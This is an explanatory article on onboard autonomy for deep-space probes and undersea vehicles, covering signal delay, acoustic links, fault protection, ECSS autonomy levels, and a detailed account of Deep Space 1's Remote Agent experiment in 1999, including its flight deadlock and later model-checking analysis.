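# Onboard autonomy in spacecraft and undersea vehicles that cannot be controlled live

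## Why these vehicles cannot be steered live

Onboard autonomy is a vehicle's ability to keep working and cope with failures for some period without instructions from its operators. Every uncrewed spacecraft has a little. Spacecraft far from Earth need a great deal, as do the landers and rovers they deliver and autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are untethered robots that carry out missions by themselves. Operators cannot steer these vehicles the way a pilot on the ground flies a drone, because a radio signal takes minutes or hours to cross interplanetary distances, and seawater absorbs radio almost at once. Operators must therefore decide in advance what the vehicle should do when no signal reaches it, and which decisions it may make without their approval (its delegated authority).

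### Light delay

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 299,800 km per second, and better equipment cannot make them faster. Light delay, the time a signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft, is the distance divided by that speed. For the Moon, the delay is 1.3 seconds each way, which makes live control awkward but workable. Soviet crews drove two Lunokhod rovers there by remote control in the early 1970s.

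The signal delay between Earth and Mars varies because the distance between them changes about sevenfold as they orbit the Sun. At the average distance of 225 million km, a signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel one way (225,000,000 km ÷ 299,800 km/s ≈ 750 seconds). NASA gives a range of 3 to 22 minutes for commands to its Perseverance rover. Another NASA page gives 4 to 24 minutes, but a 24-minute delay would require a distance of 432 million km, which is more than the two orbits allow, so the first range is better. The delay does not fall to its minimum at every close approach. In 2022 the planets came no nearer than about 80 million km, according to Science Norway, and a signal takes about four and a half minutes to cover that distance.

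| Signal path | Distance | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Earth to Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Radio, Mars at its nearest | 56 million km | 3.1 min | 6.2 min |
| Radio, Mars on average | 225 million km | 12.5 min | 25 min |
| Radio, Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22.3 min | 44.6 min |
| Radio, Jupiter | 778 million km | 43 min | 1 h 27 min |
| Radio, Saturn | 1.43 billion km | 79 min | 2 h 39 min |
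| Radio, Neptune | 4.5 billion km | 4.2 h | 8.3 h |
| Radio, Voyager 1 in November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 24 h | 48 h |
| Sound, through 3 km of seawater | 3 km | 2 s | 4 s |

The rows for Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune use each planet's average distance from the Sun. Earth's motion adds or subtracts up to eight minutes each way.

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the extreme case. It reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. That week, the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told an audience, "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft" (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*).

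Mission controllers track two times because a spacecraft's signals arrive after a delay. Spacecraft event time is when something happens at the spacecraft, and Earth received time is when the signal reporting it reaches Earth. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the two were more than 13 minutes apart, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*.

### Radio and sound in seawater

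Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave's field falls to about 37 per cent of its strength. In seawater it is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. A 1 MHz signal, in the medium-wave broadcast band, has a skin depth of 25 centimetres, so 2.5 metres of water (ten skin depths) weaken its field by a factor of about 22,000. At the gigahertz frequencies that satellites use, where the formula is less accurate, the skin depth is about a centimetre. Navies send radio messages to submerged submarines at frequencies below 30 kHz, but this method requires enormous transmitters on land, carries very little data and works in only one direction.

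Sound travels much farther through seawater than radio does, and acoustic modems use it to carry data as coded pulses. But it moves at only about 1,500 metres per second, roughly 200,000 times slower than light. A sound signal takes about as long to cross two kilometres of water as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon.

The tighter restriction is how little data an acoustic link can carry. Typical modems work over one to ten kilometres and send from about a hundred to tens of thousands of bits per second, reaching the higher rates only at short range or in good conditions. Water absorbs high-frequency sound quickly, at about 1 decibel per kilometre at 10 kHz but more than 30 at 100 kHz, so long links have to use low frequencies, which carry less data. Echoes from the surface and the seabed also smear the pulses. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about two and a quarter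 hours to send.

An undersea vehicle has to raise an antenna above the surface to use a satellite link, and it can also take a GPS fix there. Gliders, slow AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for months, spend hours underwater, then surface for some minutes to report and receive orders. An ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, is often hundreds of metres thick, so a vehicle beneath it cannot surface for a satellite link or GPS fix.

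### Delay, low data rate and no contact

*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, lists three separate communication constraints: long latencies, limited bandwidth and intermittent connectivity. They are worth keeping separate because each interferes with a different part of an overseer's job, which is to see what the vehicle is doing, decide whether that is acceptable, and intervene if it is not.

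Signal delay gives operators a complete but outdated picture of the vehicle. If a rover at average Mars distance starts to slip while moving at 100 metres an hour, the operator sees the slip 12.5 minutes later. A stop command sent at once takes another 12.5 minutes to arrive, and by then the rover has driven about 40 metres further. The delay matters little when the rover is parked, because the operator can take as long as needed to decide. A descent to the surface of Mars takes about seven minutes, less than the average one-way delay, so the first sign of trouble would reach Earth after the landing was over.

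A low data rate can leave a supervisor able to intervene in time but unaware that there is a reason to. When someone on a ship supervises an AUV two kilometres away by acoustic modem, an order to stop arrives in a second or two, but the vehicle sends back only its position, depth, battery charge and a few status codes. Spacecraft face this too, since received power falls with the square of distance and a weaker signal carries fewer bits. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calculates the link for a hypothetical Mars spacecraft that can send 64 kilobits per second over most of its range. Near its farthest point, with the Sun in the way, that link fails, and the rate has to be cut to 4 kilobits per second to restore it.

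Without contact, an overseer can neither monitor a vehicle nor command it. The most common cause is a planet blocking the signal. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025, a routine passage that should have lasted less than an hour, but contact did not resume. Engineers listened for faint signals and sent commands without knowing whether the spacecraft could receive them, according to Ars Technica's *After 11 years at Mars, NASA's MAVEN spacecraft went out* (2026), and NASA gave up in June 2026. During the search, the Sun came between Earth and Mars and prevented communication for nearly three weeks, from 29 December to 16 January.

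That alignment, solar conjunction, happens for Mars about every two years. In 2023 NASA stopped sending commands to its Mars fleet for two weeks because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt the signals. The spacecraft kept sending health reports for most of that time. *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), mentions only two days of complete silence, when Mars was fully behind the Sun's disk. During the 2013 conjunction, the Curiosity rover sent daily beeps straight to Earth while its controllers held back commands for almost four weeks. In both cases, operators could still monitor the spacecraft to some extent but chose not to intervene. Roy Gladden, manager of the Mars relay network, gave the reason in JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction and Why Does It Matter?* (2019), saying that a spacecraft might "act on a corrupted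 command".

On 14 November 2026, Voyager 1's team learned that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries the data, still arrived strongly, so engineers knew that the transmitter was on and the antenna was pointing at Earth, but very little else. The fault remained at the end of the month, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). A similar fault in November 2023 took until June 2024 to fix.

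### The operating cycle

Operators work in a cycle built around contact windows, the scheduled periods when they can exchange data with the vehicle. This avoids most of the problems of steering it live.

A Mars rover's command cycle usually lasts about a day. The team first reads the latest telemetry, the measurements and status reports sent by the rover, to find out where it is, how much charge it has and whether the previous commands ran. Scientists and engineers agree on what to do next. Engineers then write the plan as a command sequence, a list of timed instructions, and use rules and simulations to check, for example, that there is enough power and that no two activities need the same instrument at once. According to NASA, the planners for Perseverance end their shift by handing a document called the Radsheet to the "Ace", the controller who sends the commands to Mars, and the rover's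 antenna must point towards Earth at the right moment to receive them. The rover then carries out the sequence with nobody watching, and its next telemetry starts the cycle again.

An AUV crew does much the same from a ship, loading a mission file before launch and reading the results when the vehicle surfaces or comes back aboard.

In this arrangement nearly all human judgement comes before transmission, which puts a heavy load on the checking. A European standard, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), has a rule for the worst mistakes: no command that runs at the wrong time, or with the spacecraft in the wrong configuration, may lead to the loss of the mission. One way to comply is to make dangerous functions need two independent commands, such as ARM and then FIRE. (ECSS is the standards body of the European Space Agency, national agencies and the European space industry.)

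### What operators prepare in advance

The success of a command sequence depends on how well operators predict what the vehicle will encounter. A goal command depends less on prediction because it states what to achieve and leaves the vehicle to work out the steps. For example, "turn 30 degrees, drive 12 metres, take an image at 14:05" becomes "photograph that outcrop before 15:00". Onboard software plans the turns and can replan them if a wheel slips. NASA gave goal commands to a deep-space probe in 1999, using the Remote Agent software on Deep Space 1.

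Fault protection is onboard software that detects failures and responds to them without operators. ECSS calls for it to work in layers, with the ground team as the top layer. Each layer should pass up only the failures it cannot fix. If a message on an internal data line fails, for example, the software should first retry it, then perhaps switch to a spare unit. Fault protection must not react to a single odd reading, and it should not depend on the functions it is checking, so a monitor for the steering system might use different sensors from the steering system.

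When the lower layers fail, a spacecraft falls back on safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops its mission, protects its power and temperature, and waits for commands from Earth. Software may put the spacecraft into safe mode on its own, but under the ECSS rules only the ground may start the return to normal operations. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that safe mode hold for at least ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, so a mission whose longest conjunction is two weeks should be able to hold it for at least 24 days. Safe mode does not guarantee survival. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 after a safe-mode attitude left a battery facing the Sun.

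A command-loss timer guards against the possibility that a spacecraft is otherwise working but cannot receive commands. Each command from Earth resets the timer. If it runs out, typically after days or weeks, the onboard software treats the lack of commands as a fault and starts a set response, such as switching to the backup receiver. Operators must set the timer to last longer than the planned pause in commands at conjunction, or it will trigger the response when nothing is wrong.

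An abort is less drastic than safe mode. It ends the current activity early and takes the vehicle to a prepared fallback. For example, a spacecraft close to an asteroid backs away. An AUV in open water drops a weight and floats to the surface, which works well except under ice.

### Stating how much a vehicle may decide

Engineers have tried to define levels of delegated authority. The ECSS standard has four, for executing normal mission operations. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to people.

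| Level | What happens on board | What operators decide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Little: the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, with some stored commands for safety | Almost every step, as it happens |
| E2 | The spacecraft runs a pre-planned schedule of stored commands | Every step and its timing, in advance |
| E3 | Operations adapt: events on board trigger prepared procedures | Which events count, and what each one triggers |
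| E4 | The spacecraft replans its own operations to meet goals | The goals, and the limits around them |

On the ECSS autonomy scale, a rover that follows a timed list of commands is at E2, and the Remote Agent is at E4. ECSS wrote the scale for spacecraft, but it also fits undersea vehicles fairly well. A glider that visits fixed waypoints is at E2, and one that changes its dive pattern when it meets a temperature front is at E3.

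The ECSS autonomy scale covers only normal operations. ECSS has separate rules for fault management, so a spacecraft rated E2 may still have wide authority to reconfigure itself when something breaks. The scale also doesn't measure how serious a wrong decision would be, so choosing which rock to photograph and choosing when to release a parachute could both be rated E3.

The conditions that ECSS attaches to autonomy at any level are perhaps more useful for oversight. The ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and in normal operation a function that the ground has switched off stays off until the ground restores it. The spacecraft must report every significant action that its autonomy takes. Deep-space missions should be able to continue normal work without contact, typically for ten days plus the longest conjunction. Because the command to switch a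 function off is subject to light delay, operators can use it to withdraw authority before the next landing attempt or the next week of driving, but it would arrive too late to stop a manoeuvre that is over in minutes.

Those levels describe what designers have granted. The paper by de Curtò and colleagues proposes a number for what physics forces on them, the Autonomy Necessity Score:

ANS = min(1, log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5)

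Here τ is the round-trip delay in seconds. Each tenfold increase in delay adds about 0.2 to the score, which reaches its maximum of 1 at a delay of roughly 28 hours. A satellite near Earth with a one-second delay scores 0.06, a Mars mission with an 840-second delay scores 0.585, and a probe at Saturn scores 0.796.

The score does not measure the need for autonomy, though it works as a compressed scale of delay. The paper describes it as derived from the ratio of delay to the time in which a critical event unfolds, but the formula omits the event, so a navigation satellite orbiting Mars and a lander on its way down both get 0.585. The lowest score, 0.008, goes to a group of underwater minesweeping vehicles, on an assumed round trip of 0.1 seconds. In that time sound can reach a point only 75 metres away and return. Over the 3 km acoustic link analysed in the same paper, the round trip is four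 seconds and the score rises to 0.14, higher than for the Earth satellites. A vehicle beyond acoustic range has no round trip to enter into the formula. The ratio of delay to event time would be a better measure of that need. For the landing, it is 840 seconds of delay divided by about 420 seconds of descent, or 2. For an orbiter whose problem can wait a day, it is about 0.01.

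## Deep Space 1: the Remote Agent takes command, 1999

In May 1999 NASA's Deep Space 1 probe was about 96 million km from Earth, a little over five minutes away by radio. It was cruising towards an asteroid on an ion engine, which pushes very gently for hours or days at a time. A radio round trip took eleven minutes, about 0.015 of the length of a 12-hour burn, so by that measure the probe hardly needed autonomy. It was a reasonable place to test autonomy because people on Earth would usually have time to step in.

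NASA had launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 technologies, including its engine and a way of reporting the probe's condition with one of four radio tones. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed the Remote Agent, software that accepted goals and worked out the detailed commands on board.

Operators normally do that work on Earth. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how operators compare the telemetry afterwards with a simulator's predictions, which makes them highly certain of what the spacecraft is doing. But if a part fails partway through a command sequence, fault protection may have to abort the sequence and put the spacecraft into safe mode, and the planned observations are lost.

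The Cassini probe, on its way to Saturn since 1997, had one exception built in. If its main engine shut down during the burn to enter orbit, the software could switch to the backup engine, recalculate the remaining change in speed, and restart the sequence. Engineers had designed that ability for a single manoeuvre. The Remote Agent's designers wanted a general version that could write a new plan whenever the old one failed. In late 1995, their prototype did this in a simulation of Cassini's arrival, which won them a place on Deep Space 1.

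### From a goal to commands

The Remote Agent had four parts. A mission manager stored the goals, a planner/scheduler turned them into a plan, an executive carried the plan out, and a diagnosis program named Livingstone worked out what state the hardware was in. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the team's validation report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists only two stored goals for the flight. They were to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours and to spend an hour a day on orbit determination, which means working out where the probe is and where it is heading.

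The orbit goal starts in the mission manager's list of goals. The list could in principle cover a whole mission, but planning effort typically grows exponentially with the number of goals, so markers divide the list into stretches of hours or days. The manager selects the goals for the next stretch and combines them with the state the executive expects the spacecraft to be in when that stretch begins.

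The planner has a model of the spacecraft's possible activities and the rules that connect them. According to the model, orbit determination needs photographs of certain asteroids, whose known positions serve as landmarks. The planner queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids and adds a task to photograph them. Another rule requires the camera to point at the asteroid throughout that task, so the planner adds a turn and gets an estimate of its duration from the attitude-control software. It must also schedule the photographs so that they don't overlap with engine burns. The rules for a burn require 2,416 watts, a steady attitude, and the engine to be in standby immediately before and after.

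Each kind of activity has its own timeline, and the planner searches for an arrangement of all the timelines that breaks no rule. When it reaches a dead end, it returns to its most recent choice and tries another. On the probe's 20 MHz processor, the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan with 15 to 25 activities.

The executive then breaks the plan down further, turning "Take navigation images", for example, into a series of exposures and a check that the camera stays on. Several tasks run at once as threads, strands of a program that take turns on the processor. The plan gives most start and end times as ranges, so a task can overrun a little without disrupting the others. If a task needs a condition to hold, such as a switch being on, the executive locks that condition. If the condition then fails, the executive interrupts the tasks that depend on it and tries to restore it.

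Livingstone receives a copy of each command and predicts which sensor readings should follow. Its model is deliberately coarse, with readings such as "current is zero" or "current is not zero". Each component has a short list of modes. A switch, for instance, can be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or unknown. To diagnose a fault, Livingstone looks for the most likely combination of modes that is consistent with the commands and the readings. The model contained 12 switches with seven modes each and 12 switch sensors with four, and these alone allow about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Livingstone therefore starts with the most probable ones and uses each contradiction to rule out others. The "unknown" mode fits any behaviour, so Livingstone can diagnose a failed part even when nobody foresaw that kind of failure.

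### A camera switch stuck on

The team could not count on anything breaking during the test, so it fed the agent false sensor readings that imitated failures. In one of them, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. This simulated failure lasted the whole run, so it also kept the agent from switching the camera off between uses. The managers of Deep Space 1 had ruled that out in March 1999 because they were worried about thermal effects.

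The episode began when the plan called for the camera to be turned off after a photo session. The executive commanded the switch off, and Livingstone predicted the readings for that position, but the actual readings showed the switch still on. Because a faulty position sensor can give a wrong reading when the switch itself is fine, the model treated sensors as parts that can fail and also included sensors for electrical current.

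Livingstone passed its diagnosis to the executive, which requested a repair. Livingstone then searched the same model for the easiest action that would reach the desired state, and the simplest candidate was to send the command again. The original task still counted as running normally during these attempts because the planner had allowed it spare time.

On Deep Space 1, the motors that swivelled the engine nozzle and those that turned the solar panels shared one electronics board. Resetting the board to fix an engine problem would also have interrupted control of the panels. A repair chosen for one device in isolation could therefore create a new fault, so Livingstone had to account for the requirements of the rest of the plan.

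Repeated commands failed to move the camera switch, so the agent classed it as permanently stuck. The executive then dropped the rest of the plan and put the spacecraft into a standby state. This was less drastic than safe mode, since the ordinary flight software did not treat it as a fault. The executive sent the planner a description of the current situation, including the stuck switch, and the planner produced a new plan that kept the camera on and counted its power use against the total. Work resumed once the plan was ready. On most missions of the time, a failure that broke the plan during routine cruise would have waited for people on Earth to deal with it.

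### Limits on its authority

The agent could choose how to reach a goal and, within its model, how to respond to failures. The goals came from Earth, and operators could edit them during the flight. Operators could also leave less to the agent by sending more detail. The team defined six levels of use. At level 1, immediate commands from the ground bypassed the agent. At level 3, the ground wrote the plan and the executive carried it out, and at level 6, the ground sent only goals. According to Pell and colleagues, this range was a key requirement of the operators, who did not want full autonomy at all times.

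The model ruled out many potential problems. It allowed only attitudes that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and for the flight the team narrowed these to two kinds, with either the main antenna towards Earth or the camera towards an asteroid. The operations team supplied a power limit. The agent controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, but Livingstone also monitored power switches that the agent did not control, so that it could request an end to the experiment if one was in an unexpected position.

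All messages to and from the agent passed through a separate program, the Remote Agent Manager, which was part of the ordinary flight software and had been on board since launch. The manager responded to three control messages, to start the agent, stop it normally or abort it. When the agent was not running, the manager discarded any messages meant for the agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that this tight control helped persuade the project that operators could easily regain command of the spacecraft.

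A single command, from either the ground or the probe's own fault protection, could disable the agent. The onboard route mattered because the probe could not communicate with Earth while its camera was aimed at an asteroid, and even with a good link a command took five minutes to arrive. The conventional fault protection stayed active throughout, but the team set the agent's thresholds slightly lower so that it would react to a fault first. If the agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault in the usual way.

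The agent was also limited to 32 of the probe's 128 megabytes of memory and 45 per cent of the processor, and it ran at a lower priority than the program for ordinary command sequences. With these arrangements in place, the team thought the agent could endanger the spacecraft only by exhausting shared resources or issuing improper commands. They tested the first risk by making the agent run a script that deliberately used up memory, processor time and radio capacity. For the second, engineers responsible for each subsystem read through the commands the agent had issued in rehearsals, and a program checked those commands against the flight rules.

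### Testing software that writes its own plans

The Remote Agent was harder to test than a fixed command sequence because its planner could produce a huge number of sequences. The best test equipment was scarce and ran only in real time, and the team completed ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic rigs. They therefore ran many cases on cheap, fast simulators and kept the realistic rigs for the few that needed them.

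| Platform | What it consisted of | Speed against real time | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times | Planner tests, repeated for six software releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | Real-time processors with the team's simulators | 7 times (Babybed), 1 (Radbed) | A wide range of normal and faulty situations |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor with the project's simulators | 1 | Six of the likeliest or most serious problems |
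| Hotbench and DS1 testbed | Flight computers and spare flight hardware | 1 | The normal scenario, and checks of spacecraft safety |

Nayak and colleagues report roughly 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions. The later validation report lists 269 planner tests on the workstations and 54 on the real-time simulators, plus 110 tests of Livingstone on likely failures.

The bug counts disagree by more than that. The Nayak paper reports that the team found and fixed over 800 in six months on the simple simulators. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, gives 100 to 200 in 18 months, also on simple test platforms. The project's database held 580 problem reports from two years, some of which were reminders or requests for changes. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap, since developers often fixed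 bugs without filing a report, but if the two papers' figures cover the same set of bugs, they cannot both be right.

The planner tests had a gap that was not discovered until 1999. The team had chosen test cases so that every pair of parameter values occurred together at least once. These tests found many bugs but could miss problems that arose only from a combination of three values: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next photography session began, and how long the turn to the first asteroid lasted. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take over an hour. In such cases the planner worked as designed but kept revising its choices until it ran out of time. This was most likely to happen when something had already gone wrong and the spacecraft needed a new plan.

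It was too late to rebuild the tests, so the team focused on when a new plan might be needed. A request for one could come in any of the 172,800 seconds of a two-day run, but the plan's structure changes only at certain times, such as when there is no longer enough time for a turn before the next session. The team identified 25 of these boundary times by hand and wrote 88 test cases at, near and between them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

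From January 1999, every bug fix needed the approval of a change board of senior project members, who examined the exact lines of code that would change and then voted. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered software that had already gone through months of tests, and there was no time to repeat them all. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and arrange the flight so that the agent would not encounter it.

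### The week of 17 May

The team had planned to win the project's confidence in stages. It would begin with a 12-hour run that used a plan written on the ground and left the engine off, followed by a six-day run with planning on board. The six-day run shrank to two days in March, when the project limited thrusting to about 12 hours. Then on 6 May an unrelated problem sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed time to prepare for its asteroid encounter in July, which left only one of the three weeks set aside for the experiment. The managers skipped the 12-hour run and went straight to planning on board.

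Telemetry confirming the start reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Almost as soon as the planner began planning, the graph of its progress showed much more backtracking than in an identical test on the ground the day before. The resulting plan was correct. The team later found that the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the test platform, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues reasonably treat this as a demonstration of robustness, but they admit that their own discomfort mirrored what critics of autonomy had been saying. The camera failure, the new plan, the photographs and the start of the engine then went as intended.

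At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the engine failed to shut down as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of the agent was running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team left the software running and used low-level commands to collect information from it. A command from the ground ended the run at 4:10 p.m., according to a JPL status report reproduced in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The team had found the cause by late that afternoon, and estimated that the agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

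The telemetry averaged only ten bits per second, but it reported each significant event. Engineers could see immediately that the agent was still running and had not abandoned its plan, which narrowed the search. One of their displays could not handle missing packets and sometimes showed the wrong status for the plan.

**Wednesday 19 May.** Overnight, the team had written a patch for the bug and, in about ten hours, designed and tested a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The project's managers accepted the run but rejected the patch, because it had not been tested enough in their view and the bug was very unlikely to recur in six hours. They chose to fly software with a known fault, as the change board had done earlier, but this time with a contingency procedure ready.

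The new run began on the morning of Friday 21 May and went well until the engine was due to start. A message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the agent, and the team never established why. Without the confirmation, the agent stopped sending start-up commands, and its information about the engine was wrong from then on. The team had known that lost messages could cause this error. Resending the readings at intervals would have prevented it, but the team had judged that to be outside the scope of an experiment. The error was harmless, and the agent went on to handle three simulated failures correctly. It reset an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor was at fault rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared to be stuck closed.

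### Two threads, each asleep

The bug that left the engine running was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two threads act in a particular order. The two threads belonged to the executive and took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. A simplified version of one of them looks like this:

```
repeat:
    if no new signal from B has arrived:
        sleep until B signals
    do the work
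    signal B
```

Thread B does the same with the names swapped. The check in the second line is meant to let A carry on without sleeping if B signals while A is still busy. It uses a counter, which goes up by one with every signal, to detect whether a new one has arrived. The problem is the brief gap between the check and the sleep.

| Moment | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the counter and finds no new signal | Busy with its work |
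| 2 | Waits for its next turn on the processor | Signals A, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nobody |
| 3 | Still waiting for its turn | Finds no new signal from A and goes to sleep |
| 4 | Resumes after its check and goes to sleep | Asleep |

A and B will each signal the other only after waking, so neither ever wakes. Programmers call this a deadlock. If B's signal had come slightly earlier, A's check would have found it, and if it had come slightly later, it would have woken A. The fix is to put both the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the other thread cannot interrupt.

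Ordinary testing is poor at finding such a fault because the tester controls the inputs but not the order in which threads run. The same test can pass a thousand times and then fail. The bug appeared after less than a day in space, though JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) says that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

### The 1997 model-checking study

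In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues at Ames examined part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a model of the software can reach, including every order in which its threads might run. This is difficult because the number of states can be very large. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the upper limit as N^K for K processes with N states each, so five processes of 20 states can have up to 3.2 million combinations.

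To keep the number down, the group left out most of the program. They wrote a 500-line model of the part that handled locks on spacecraft conditions, working from about 3,000 lines of Lisp, the Remote Agent's language. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took another week, with individual runs lasting no more than 20 seconds. They checked whether a task always releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that depends on a broken condition eventually stops.

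The answer to both was no. Using SPIN, they found five errors. Four came from threads interleaving in unexpected ways, and the fifth only caused some code to run twice. One of the four involved a thread that compared the locked conditions with the actual state of the spacecraft and slept whenever nothing had changed. If a change arrived after the thread's last check but before it slept, the thread missed it. The group proposed putting the check and the sleep in a critical section.

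The same pattern stopped the executive in flight, in a different piece of code. Programmers wrote that code after the study ended, and nobody ran the model checker on it. Havelund and colleagues explain that their job was to evaluate the method, and that they had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the researchers tested whether model checking could have caught it. On the Friday of the second run they obtained the executive's source code, without being told where the fault was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group received them on Saturday, and by Sunday morning it had built a small Java model in which the checker found the deadlock. The researchers already knew that the failure involved an exchange of signals between two processes, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that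 a model checker can settle a specific suspicion within hours. To find the error without a specific suspicion, they would have had to model much more of the program.

Bernard and colleagues drew a similar lesson. They had focused their tests on the models of the spacecraft, assuming that this would also test the underlying programs well enough. They now recommended formally verifying those programs, arguing that the cost could be spread over every mission that used them.

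### How much the flight proved

The team and JPL both reported that the Remote Agent had met 100 per cent of its objectives. Each objective was a capability, such as generating a plan on board, rejecting a goal that could not be met, or replanning after a simulated failure, and one successful example was enough to meet it. The figure is accurate, but it does not show how reliably the agent would have performed over a month or a year. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, had presented the design as a way to operate spacecraft very reliably over long periods. JPL counted 29 hours for the first run, but the executive was stuck for at least the last nine. Including Friday's six hours, the agent was actually in command for about 26 hours, with engineers following the telemetry around the clock.

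The agent diagnosed four failures, all of which the team had chosen and rehearsed, but neither of the two real ones. Livingstone's model covered switches, valves, sensors and the engine but not the executive's threads, so it could not detect a deadlock there. JPL's press release said the agent could diagnose "its own problems" and credited it with supplying the clues to the bug. According to the validation report, engineers found the cause with the help of telemetry and commands they sent to the stuck executive.

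The unplanned events also produced the best evidence in the agent's favour. The planner handled a different set of asteroids from the one in its rehearsal, and the team had a new run ready overnight, mostly by changing goals. Nayak, the project's deputy manager at Ames, said a ground team would have needed days to write a new plan.

Even so, missions continued to use command sequences. The Remote Agent was originally part of Deep Space 1's main flight software, but in March 1997, before launch, the project switched to software derived from the Mars Pathfinder lander and reduced the agent to an experiment of at most six days. Development cost $8 million in total. The validation report lists several possible successors, including tests on the X-34 and X-37 experimental vehicles, a space telescope array and a Mars lander. NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001.

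The team described writing goals for the agent as "a black art" that only one or two people had mastered. They also reported that they could not add late changes to spacecraft procedures to the model, because each change required another round of tests. They had no method for describing how the agent would behave in new situations, so it was hard to state the limits within which it was certain to act correctly. By contrast, an operator who approves a command sequence can at least check a simulation of it.

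Before the flight, Pell and colleagues had also pointed out that the more a spacecraft decides for itself, the harder it is for operators to know what state it will be in when their next command arrives. Operators can force it into a known state first, but this interrupts its work. They can attach conditions to the command, but a fault may prevent those conditions from being met. Or they can accept less control, and only give advice and change minor details.

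Bernard and colleagues replied to such worries that conventional fault protection also acts on the spacecraft's current state without an operator's order, and that engineers trust it because they have tested it. They argued that confidence in a complex system can be built from confidence in each of its parts. The deadlock complicates that argument, because both threads did what their programmers intended and the fault lay in the timing between them.

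The planner's speed was a more basic obstacle. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, which was too slow for a landing or an orbit insertion, when operators most need a spacecraft to decide for itself. It was fast enough for a quiet cruise, when a ground team usually has time to prepare a sequence. The executive and Livingstone were fast enough for critical phases, but the flight had not tested them in one. Caution about new software also grew within months, after NASA lost two Mars missions in late 1999. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, cites recent Mars failures attributed to software as part of the challenge facing more autonomous missions. Planners descended from this work eventually ran on a satellite and on underwater vehicles.

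## Beacon tones and telemetry summaries

Deep Space 1 also tested a way to reduce how often people need to examine a spacecraft's telemetry. Engineers on deep-space missions typically collected it daily or several times a week through the Deep Space Network (DSN), NASA's worldwide set of large antennas. It usually showed that nothing was wrong, according to Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*. JPL had first developed an alternative to fit a Pluto mission into a tight budget, and tested it on Deep Space 1 as the Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment. The spacecraft would check its own readings and send a beacon tone, a simple radio signal that indicates only how urgently the spacecraft needs attention. When operators made contact, they would receive a summary of events since the last time.

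### Four tones, and silence

| Tone | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected, and operators need no engineering telemetry | A quiet cruise with all readings in range |
| Interesting | Something has happened that is not urgent, so operators should make contact when convenient | A device reset that cleared a radiation-induced error |
| Important | Operators must make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition may worsen or data may be lost | Memory nearly full |
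| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover by itself | The ion engine's swivel mount stuck |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a short public summary, suggests a deadline of a month for one of the middle tones and a week for the other. The same event can produce different tones at different times. Early in a mission, a device reset might count as urgent because nobody expected it, and operators could later downgrade it by editing an onboard table.

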